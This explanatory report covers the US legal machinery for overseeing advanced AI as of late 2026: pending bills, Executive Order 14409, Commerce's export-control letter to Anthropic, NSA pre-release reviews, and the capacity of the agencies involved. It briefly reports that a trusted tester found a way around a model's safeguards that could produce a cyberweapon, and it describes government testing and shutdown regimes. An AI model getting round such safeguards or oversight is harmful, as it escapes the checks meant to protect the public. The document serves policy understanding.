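# What powers over AI safety Congress would give existing US agencies

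## How Congress gives an agency power, and where the AI bills stand

A US federal agency can regulate private companies only as far as an act of Congress allows. The Food and Drug Administration can keep an untested drug off the market because Congress gave it that power in 1938. No act gives any agency comparable authority over the safety of advanced AI models, the large general-purpose systems that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build. In 2025 and 2026, members of both parties wrote bills and drafts that would create such authority. Most would give it to an existing department, usually the Department of Commerce. None had become law by early December 2026.

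### Statutes and executive orders

An enabling statute is a law that gives an agency its powers. It specifies which official holds a power, over whom, and within what limits. If the agency exceeds those limits, a company can sue and a court can cancel the agency's action. Congress may leave much for the agency to decide, within constitutional limits.

A president can move faster than Congress by signing an executive order, which is an instruction to the departments he heads. An order can make officials set up an office, change what the government buys, or use a power that an existing statute gives them. It cannot create a duty for a private company where no statute does. In the leading case, decided in 1952, President Truman had ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take over the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court held the seizure unlawful because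 neither the Constitution nor any act of Congress allowed it.

No statute establishes the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. The Biden administration set it up as the AI Safety Institute, and the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects the new Congress to ask how the centre's mission has changed through the two renamings. Without a statute, the department can rename, shrink or close the centre without asking Congress. Several current proposals would "codify" the centre, or write it into law, which would take that choice away from the department.

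### Authorising a programme and paying for it

Congress usually creates a programme in one act and funds it in another. The authorising act sets up the programme and often names a sum, but the money comes from an appropriations act, which different committees write, normally every year. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of June 2026, would authorise $100 million per fiscal year for CAISI, as FedScoop reported in *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Even if Congress enacted that provision unchanged, CAISI would get none of the money until Congress appropriated it, and Congress could appropriate the full amount, part of it or nothing. Federal law prohibits officials from spending money that Congress has not appropriated.

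An agency can have a legal power but lack the staff to use it. WilmerHale expects lawmakers to press CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, over staffing and budget cuts that have weakened its ability to detect and respond to attacks. AI oversight is probably more likely to have this problem than most regulation, because AI developers want to hire the same engineers who could test frontier models for an agency.

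### Binding rules and voluntary promises

A regulation, or rule, binds private parties much as an act of Congress does, and an agency or the Justice Department can seek penalties from a company that breaks it. Guidance is not binding, so if an agency publishes recommended practices for testing a model, developers can choose not to follow them.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and a group of technology executives signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Roll Call described in *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). It made each company responsible for developing its own technology safely, listed specific steps, and said it might make sense "over time" to turn those steps into laws or regulations. The commitment itself carries no penalty, but it may still have some limited legal weight. WilmerHale advises companies to check voluntary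 commitments against what they tell Congress and regulators, and against their duties under state and local law.

Earlier that day Sen. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, had asked the Senate to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department, with the power to set enforceable technical standards. He asked for unanimous consent, which fails if any senator objects, and Sen. Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, objected. Cruz said he shared the concern about safety but thought the bill gave the board and the department too much authority, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". His complaint was about who would hold the power, and the AI bills differ more on that than on whether a power should exist.

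### How an agency makes a rule

Most federal regulations go through notice-and-comment rulemaking, which Congress laid down in 1946 and which now sits in section 553 of title 5 of the US Code. The steps are these:

1. The agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and cites the statute that allows it.
2. Anyone may send written comments. Section 553 fixes no minimum period, but 60 days is common for important rules.
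3. The agency considers the comments, answers the significant ones and changes the proposal where it sees reason to.
4. It publishes the final rule with an explanation, as a rule at least 30 days before the rule takes effect.
5. People or companies that the rule harms can go to court, where judges may strike it down if it exceeds the statute or if the agency explained it badly.

The White House also reviews important rules before the agency proposes them and again before it issues the final version. An agency can skip the comment stage for good cause, such as an emergency, but courts read that exception narrowly.

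The reversing camera in American cars came out of this process. In 2008 Congress passed an act named after Cameron Gulbransen, a two-year-old who died when his father backed over him in the driveway. The act ordered the Secretary of Transportation to improve the driver's view behind the car, but left open whether to use mirrors, sensors or cameras. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the department's road-safety agency, proposed a rule in 2010 and finished it in 2014. The rule made the general instruction measurable by requiring that the driver be able to see a zone 10 feet wide and 20 feet long directly behind the vehicle. All new cars had to comply by May 2018. In 2024 Ford agreed to a civil penalty of up to $165 million, in part because it had been slow to recall cars with faulty cameras.

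Congress had given the agency three years to write that rule, but the agency took six. Safety groups and parents sued over the delay. Agencies could also miss the deadlines in the AI bills.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, has the same three links. Every regulation under it would have to follow section 553. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days from enactment to issue three sets of rules. The first would set minimum requirements for the safety plans that large developers must publish, the second would govern the licensing of private inspectors, and the third would define which changes to a model or a plan are big enough to trigger further duties. The US Attorney General, and state attorneys general who opt in, would enforce the act with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the *Section-by-Section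 Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

A 60-day comment period would take up a third of those 180 days, and the Under Secretary would also have to hire staff, draft three proposals, answer the comments and get through White House review. If the agency missed the deadline, the usual remedy would be a lawsuit asking a judge to order it to act. The act itself would require large developers to publish a safety plan within a year of enactment, without the need for a rule.

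### The proposals

The AI proposals now in circulation are at different stages. An outline describes a bill that its sponsors have yet to write or publish. A discussion draft is full legislative text that sponsors have released for comment but nobody has introduced, as LawAI explains. An introduced bill has a number and goes to one or more committees. To become law, it must pass both houses in identical form, and the president must sign it or Congress must override his veto.

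One proposal has already been through most of the early stages. Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June 2026. It would have blocked state AI laws for three years. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Over seven weeks, the sponsors reworked the Commerce Department parts into a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to Capitol Releases, they narrowed the block on state law and sharpened the auditing and reporting provisions, and the advocacy group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the June draft, endorsed the result. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill, H.R. 9925, went to House committees on 23 July with three Republican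 and three Democratic sponsors.

Trahan then published a revised version on 19 November. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that Obernolte has not formally signed on, though Trahan has said the two are still talking. The revision would leave stronger state laws in place. This is a large change from the June draft, and it may be part of the reason Obernolte, the Republican co-author, has not signed on, since he had long sought a national standard.

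The oldest proposal still under consideration is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, from Sens. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. It would set up a testing programme whose stated purpose is to give Congress evidence for later decisions about oversight. According to a summary by ObjectSecurity, a security company, the programme would be in the Department of Energy, and developers could not deploy covered models without complying with it. In September 2026 the two senators pressed their leaders for a vote, citing AI agents that had hacked public websites, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

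A cyber incident also prompted the bill from Reps. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) dates the bill to 23 July. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

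The newest texts are the most demanding. On 19 November, Reps. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). By 4 December, the outline had become a discussion draft, and Sen. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, had introduced his own bill, the MONITOR Act.

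| Proposal | Sponsors and date | Agency | Main power | Status, early December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D); 2025 | Energy | Test advanced models; bar deployment by developers that do not comply | Introduced; no floor vote | Solender; ObjectSecurity |
| Great American AI Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D); June 2026 | Commerce | Develop standards through CAISI, which would gain a statute | Discussion draft; FRONTIER Act grew out of it | Nextgov |
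| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) and four others; July 2026 | Commerce | Write rules for safety plans, license private inspectors, suspend a model in an emergency | In House committees | Rep. Trahan's office; LegiScan |
| Homeland Security shutdown bill | Lieu (D), Moran (R); July 2026 | Homeland Security | Order a shutdown in certain emergencies | Pending in the House | Roll Call |
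| AI Safety Board bill | Warner (D), Schatz (D); September 2026 | Commerce | Set enforceable standards; see new models 45 days before release | Cruz blocked quick passage | Roll Call |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan (D); November 2026 | Commerce | Oversee independent verification; block dangerous models | Published without Obernolte | Hashim and colleagues |
| SAFE AI Act | Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R); November 2026 | Commerce | Test models inside companies, set binding standards, block release | Discussion draft | Hashim and colleagues |
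| MONITOR Act | Schiff (D); December 2026 | Commerce | License each advanced model before release | Introduced | Hashim and colleagues |

The House Science Committee also produced a text on AI standards in June. Sen. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a framework in October.

Delay is a weakness of even the strongest proposals. The SAFE AI Act would give the Secretary of Commerce emergency halting powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the draft's biggest problem. A bill that became law in spring 2027 would not take full effect until late 2028.

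### The calendar

The current Congress, the 119th, ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then expires. Sponsors who want to continue must reintroduce their bills under new numbers, and committees start over. This changes little for the discussion drafts, but H.R. 9925 and S. 2938 would lose what little progress they have made.

There are few signs that Congress will pass a law before then. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by late September. Cruz said that month that he was still working with Republican leader John Thune and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill about catastrophic AI risk. House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands at the wheel" but did not promise legislation.

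Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections and will take control in January. In an alert of 17 November, WilmerHale counted 256 House seats for Democrats and 169 for Republicans, and 55 Senate seats to 44, with a few seats not yet counted. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so even with 56 seats Democrats would need four Republicans. Hawley is a plausible one, since he has called for mandatory testing before release. Cruz will lose the Commerce chairmanship, but like any senator he can still object to unanimous consent.

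President Trump would also have to sign any bill, unless two thirds of each house voted to override him. In September he dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax. But he also signed the Joint Commitment, which mentions possible later laws, so there is a small chance he would sign one.

Committees can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without him, and Democrats will chair them from January. WilmerHale expects the chairs to ask developers how they test models before release and monitor them afterwards. A subpoena can force a company to hand over documents but cannot stop it from releasing a model.

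Senators have yet to agree on which committee should lead. In September, Sen. Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, called for a bipartisan select committee, a special panel outside the standing ones, to coordinate AI policy (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Sen. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, took up the idea on 19 November in a letter to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen about the race for majority leader (Sen. Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He asked for a "day-one plan" on AI regulation and suggested a select committee with the power and resources to help the Senate keep pace, which he wrote could complement the existing committees. A day later, the Associated Press reported in *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) that Senate Democrats were still debating the best way to act fast.

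AI bills cut across committee boundaries (H.R. 9925, for example, went to more than one House committee), and a single panel could build expertise that the others lack. But the Senate would first have to create the panel, choose its members and hire its staff, while the Commerce Committee could take up a bill in January.

Much also depends on whether the new body could write legislation. Sen. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, wants a joint House-Senate committee modeled on the 1946 Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). That committee could send bills to the floor of either house. A Senate select committee could do so only if the Senate gave it that power when setting it up. Otherwise, its findings would go back to the standing committees that now have the bills.

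## What the executive branch already does without a new law

While Congress debates who should oversee advanced AI, the Trump administration already reviews some models before release. In June 2026, it made one company withdraw two of them. The administration has acted through an executive order and a series of requests, backed by a 2018 export law.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), he had been due to sign a stronger version on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. Earlier drafts set 90 days of early government access to new models, according to Washington Technology's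 *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), but the final order asks for up to 30 days.

Much of the order concerns the security of the government's own computers. Section 3 covers frontier models. The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), and the process runs as follows:

1. The Treasury, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts foreign communications, develop classified tests of how well a model can hack.
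2. They set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting CISA and White House officials.
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building meets the threshold.
4. If the model does, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
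5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The order sets no date for public release.

Developers can decline every step that involves them. Section 3 of the order also states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. That limit applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves agencies' authority under other laws. The order therefore did not prevent the Commerce Department from restricting a model under a different statute, which the department did ten days later.

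Section 5 of the order also rules out any right that developers could enforce against the government in court. If officials kept a model for 60 days, the developer could complain to the White House but could not use the order as grounds to sue.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) lists other gaps in the order, which leaves "covered frontier model" undefined and relies on existing funds. Major developers could decline to take part, or 30 days could prove too short to find the risks. Collecting sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems would give hackers a reason to attack those systems. Because the threshold is based on hacking ability, a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall below it.

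Before the order, the Commerce Department had voluntary agreements to test models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and on 5 May it announced similar ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The order gave Commerce only a consulting role.

### The letter to Anthropic

On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that, by Anthropic's account, ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

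The government did not publish the letter, but a US official confirmed that Commerce had sent it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes it as an "is-informed" letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

Export regulations cover physical goods and "technology", which includes information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Releasing such technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. The Commerce Department usually adds items to its control list by regulation, but it can act faster by sending a single company an is-informed letter, which notifies the company that it now needs a licence. The letter takes effect immediately, with no comment period.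 Commerce had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but nobody had enforced export controls against access to an AI model before.

Rozenshtein finds the legal theory plausible for some parts of a model and doubtful for others. It is clearest for the weights, the billions of numbers that make up a model, because anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would affect the company's foreign staff and not its ordinary users. Some outputs, such as help with a cyberattack, arguably count as technology too. Using a model over the internet is much less clearly an export. In January the House passed a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend export controls to foreign remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

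The two sides also disagreed about the facts. Sacks said that a partner both sides trusted had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could produce a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the tester had found a narrow gap, which exposed a few minor vulnerabilities the government already knew about. A ban on all foreign use is easier to justify legally if the safeguards do not work. By 30 June, Commerce had authorised release to specific trusted partners.

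OpenAI had a new model, GPT-5.6, ready two weeks after the letter. On 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners, and said publicly that the government had asked it to. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, argues that OpenAI had Anthropic's treatment in mind when it agreed. This seems likely, though OpenAI may also have had its own doubts about an immediate release.

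### The unpublished framework

On 3 August the White House said it had finished the voluntary framework by the order's deadline, but it would not release the text. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order makes the hacking tests classified but does not require the framework to be secret.

Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from unnamed people who heard about a White House briefing the next day. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that, according to them, it covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define either condition. Officials from several agencies would take part in the review, during which the model would be kept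 in a high-security environment with detailed access logs and limits on which employees could use it.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Companies then don't have to hand over unfinished work, but they have little time to retrain a model if the reviewers find a problem. A company may also use a model internally for months before the government sees it.

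The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, so it does not cover the leading Chinese models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) cites a person familiar with the discussions who said the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". That incentive would also not work on the developers of the Chinese models.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework's text was still secret on 10 September. In October, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that it was still unclear which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. He calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. No law requires companies to wait for approval, but Conner thinks they will because they have seen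 what can happen to one that refuses a request. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a libertarian think tank, used nearly the same phrase in an interview with Semafor, so the criticism does not come only from Trump's opponents on the left.

The Joint Commitment that six companies signed on 29 September relies on internal controls and independent audits, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The commitment added no government check. Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026).

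### The task force and the NSA

In early October, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new White House task force on "Super Intelligence". It will consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators, AI companies and others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). A White House task force has only the regulatory powers that its members' agencies already hold. The June order did not name Clayton's office, but he oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA.

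The extent of the NSA's work on AI models is uncertain. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them. VandeHei also reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", but he names neither the models nor his sources. If he is right, officials have been deciding whether companies may release models, and they have not published the decisions or the reasons for them.

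On 3 December, the New York Times reported that some weeks earlier the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the report relied on unnamed sources and that at first neither the agency nor the companies confirmed or denied it. VandeHei then reported that the administration had asked the labs to pause after they described faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption, but he could not tell whether all the labs had paused. On 8 December the NSA pushed back on the reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

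OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement on 5 December that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. Two outlets reported a request from the NSA, so the agency probably did ask for something, but the exact terms are unknown.

Even on the newspapers' account, the NSA only made a request. No statute gives it general authority to stop a private laboratory's mathematical research. The agency faced a similar problem around 1980, when academics began publishing serious work on codes. In 1981 a panel that included academics and an NSA representative recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers to the agency before publication, and some did.

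### Older statutes that could reach a model

If a company refused a request, the administration could use several broad statutes that Congress passed to deal with war, trade and government purchasing. Recent presidents have tried to apply most of them to AI.

The strongest existing authority is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Commerce very likely used against Anthropic. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. Congress also exempted most decisions under the act from notice-and-comment rulemaking and from the usual form of judicial review, though a company can still raise constitutional objections. The act's main limit is that it concerns exports and foreigners, so a developer that checked its customers' nationality could probably keep serving Americans. The act is also weak against open models, because the regulations generally exclude published software and developers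 lose control of a model once its weights are public, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies fill defence orders before other orders, and direct materials, services and facilities to national defence. It also lets the president demand information, a power President Biden used in 2023 to order developers to report on their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. Trump rescinded that order on his first day back in office, but he or a successor could require such reports again. The government might also use the priority power to get access to a model for defence work.

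The Defense Production Act is a poor tool for stopping the release of an AI model, because Congress designed it to obtain things the country needs. The president must find that a material is scarce and essential to national defence before using the act's priority power to control how it is distributed in the civilian market. Most of the act also lapses unless Congress periodically renews it.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block or regulate transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. He must first declare a national emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad. He could use the act to bar American companies from doing business with a Chinese AI developer, for example, but it does not fit an American company selling a model to Americans. The act also forbids him to regulate trade in "informational materials",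 even indirectly. Judges relied on that exception in 2020 when they blocked Trump's restrictions on TikTok, and a developer could argue that a chatbot's answers qualify too. The Supreme Court read the act narrowly in February 2026, holding that it does not authorise tariffs.

Procurement law also lets the government set conditions on what it buys. In May, Axios reported that the White House was working on a plan for the Pentagon to safety-test models before federal, state and local governments used them. The Defense Department has gone further with Anthropic by seeking to designate it a "supply chain risk". Rozenshtein calls this legally dubious, and Anthropic has fought it in court. But purchasing conditions give the government no influence over a company that does not want federal contracts. They also have to relate to the purchase. Several federal appeals courts blocked President Biden's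 vaccination requirement for contractors' employees because they thought it went beyond what the purchasing statute allows.

None of these laws sets a safety standard for advanced models, so an official who invoked such a law would have to decide alone how much danger was too much.

### The dispute over voluntary review

The best argument for voluntary review is speed. The administration finished its framework two months after Trump signed the order, while the rule on reversing cameras took six years. Officials can also change a request within days if a test reveals a new danger, whereas a threshold set in law could be outdated before Congress amended it. BGR calls the voluntary framework a "workable starting point", and the Congressional Research Service thinks early access may help agencies find vulnerabilities sooner.

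Supporters can also point to the NSA's expertise. VandeHei writes that no other federal agency has the skills and staff to test the top models, and he considers the government's handling of the encryption findings smart and proactive. Some secrecy is hard to avoid because publishing a test of hacking ability could help attackers.

This does not explain why the framework itself is secret. Fortune (2026) reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable rules, complained that a public-safety rulebook does not work if only tech companies know its contents. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" in another Fortune article (2026). The secrecy may also reduce participation. People in the industry told Semafor that companies left out of the briefings might not volunteer for review because they knew too little about it.

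Critics worry most about favouritism. After the letter to Anthropic, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking ability. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was already in a legal fight with the company, publicly celebrated the restriction. Thierer said the administration's priority seemed to have become "taking down Anthropic", according to R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026). Conner imagines the administration secretly naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democratic National Committee. He has no evidence that this has happened, and he accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The government has published neither the letter nor its tests, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic's models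 were more dangerous than their rivals or the company was out of favour.

A company in Anthropic's position also has few ways to object. It can sue over a formal order, as Anthropic did over the Pentagon's designation, but if it agrees to a request, a court usually has no decision to review. And a developer has good reason not to sue officials who will examine its next model. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) describes the order as dependent on broad executive discretion and meant to avoid both rulemaking and accountability.

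The arrangement may also be short-lived. Biden's 2023 order on AI lasted less than 15 months, and any president could cancel Trump's order just as easily. Companies could drop out too, perhaps when a competitor was about to release a better model.

The argument from speed is strong for emergencies such as the encryption findings, but weaker for routine reviews of new models, because the government expects those reviews and has time to agree on public rules.

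### What an act of Congress would change

Under the executive order, developers can legally withhold new models from the government. A statute such as the SAFE AI Act would require them to cooperate with testing even if they disliked the current administration or thought a review would reduce their sales.

An agency that set the threshold by regulation would usually have to go through notice and comment as well. It could still keep the details of its hacking tests classified, but developers would know in advance which models the rules covered.

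A developer could then ask a court to compare a decision with the standard in the statute. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for something similar days before the June letter. He wrote that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment showed unacceptable risks, with protections against political favouritism. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process.

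An act would be harder to undo because a new president could not repeal it alone, though he could enforce it weakly or ask Congress to cut its funding. It would not automatically remove the executive branch's older powers, so Conner wants disclosure and judicial review to apply to every restriction on a model, whichever statute the administration uses. Without such a provision, officials who found the new procedure too slow could send another is-informed letter instead.

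## The departments that would oversee the most powerful models

Most current proposals would rely on the Department of Commerce, but the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would rely on the Department of Energy and the Lieu-Moran bill on the Department of Homeland Security. All three departments have some relevant experience, but none has enough staff to carry out the stronger bills.

### Commerce's testing centre

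The Commerce Department tests models through a small centre in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement science agency founded in 1901. NIST publishes standards on subjects ranging from weights to encryption, but it does not regulate. Companies usually follow its standards because customers or other agencies expect them to.

The Biden administration announced the centre in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it examine their models before release, and by the end of that year it had tested a model from each company with its British counterpart and published the results. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025. The centre was to pay more attention to the potential of commercial AI while still evaluating safety, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). Commerce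 Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of regulation "under the guise of national security" and said that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", as Executive Gov's *Commerce Dept to Reorganize AI Safety Institute to Advance AI Development* reported.

The name CAISSI followed in 2026, when the federal government began using "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate, according to *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026).

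The centre's tasks have changed less than its name. Its official NIST web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, lists voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of dangerous abilities, especially in hacking, biology and chemical weapons. The page also lists a diplomatic task, guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

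In April 2026 the administration hired a director for the centre and fired him within days, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). The centre still had no permanent leader in November. It had also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

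Commerce may also have lost day-to-day control of the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official said the move was due to coordination problems with Commerce. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

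### The rest of the department

Commerce also has an enforcement agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls. Its agents investigate illegal shipments and can make arrests, and its analysts work with classified intelligence. NIST has no comparable experience forcing companies to comply with rules. A new AI office could borrow investigators and lawyers from the bureau, but their expertise is in exports, and they would need others to judge whether a model was dangerous.

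The June restriction on Anthropic gave Congress a chance to see how Commerce uses export controls. Four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick to ask for the restriction's legal basis, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Dean Ball, who was the main author of the administration's 2025 AI plan and was about to join OpenAI, said the government's approval requirements "change constantly and are always a secret". The administration had lifted the controls on both models by the time Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) published their *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

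Other parts of Commerce exist to help companies sell their products. In July, the department's National AI Center was working to connect American AI firms with federal buyers (Smith 2026, *National AI Center to Connect AI Firms With Federal Buyers*). It planned to work with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, to evaluate products for government use. Under most of the bills, the Secretary of Commerce, whose department promotes these companies, would also be responsible for the safety of their models.

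### Writing the centre into law

Two proposals from June 2026 would write the centre into law. One is section 102 of Obernolte and Trahan's draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The other is H.R. 9363, also led by Obernolte, which the House Science Committee approved unanimously on 25 June. The committee's version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

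| | Great American AI Act draft | House Science text |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Commerce, with no bureau specified | NIST |
| Authorised funding | $100 million a year, fiscal 2027 to 2029 | $20 million a year, fiscal 2027 to 2032 |
| Fees | From large developers and licensed inspectors, up to the centre's costs | None |
| Technical experts on special pay | No limit on number | At most 15 |
| Regulatory role | License private inspectors; refer cases to the Attorney General | None |
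| Expiry | Three years after enactment | Five years after enactment |

The draft would turn the centre into a modest regulator. Most of its director's 27 listed duties involve research, advice and voluntary guidelines, but one is to license the private bodies that audit developers and to discipline those that do poor work. The Secretary of Commerce could write rules on minimum quality standards, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The director could make rules about fees.

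Those fees may matter more than the $100 million, which Congress would still have to appropriate each year. The draft would put the fees in a separate Treasury account, and the director could spend from it without further appropriation. This would make it harder for a hostile Congress or White House to deprive the centre of money, and developers would pay part of the cost of overseeing them.

Both texts would let the Secretary pay scientists and engineers up to the vice president's official salary, which is a little under $300,000, compared with just under $200,000 at the top of the ordinary civil-service scale. Leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times the higher figure, so the centre would still depend on people who wanted the work for reasons other than pay. The draft's section on the centre, including its licensing duties and special pay, would also lapse three years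 after enactment unless Congress renewed it, which could make recruitment harder. The Secretary could take 60 days of that time to set up the centre and a further three months to appoint a director.

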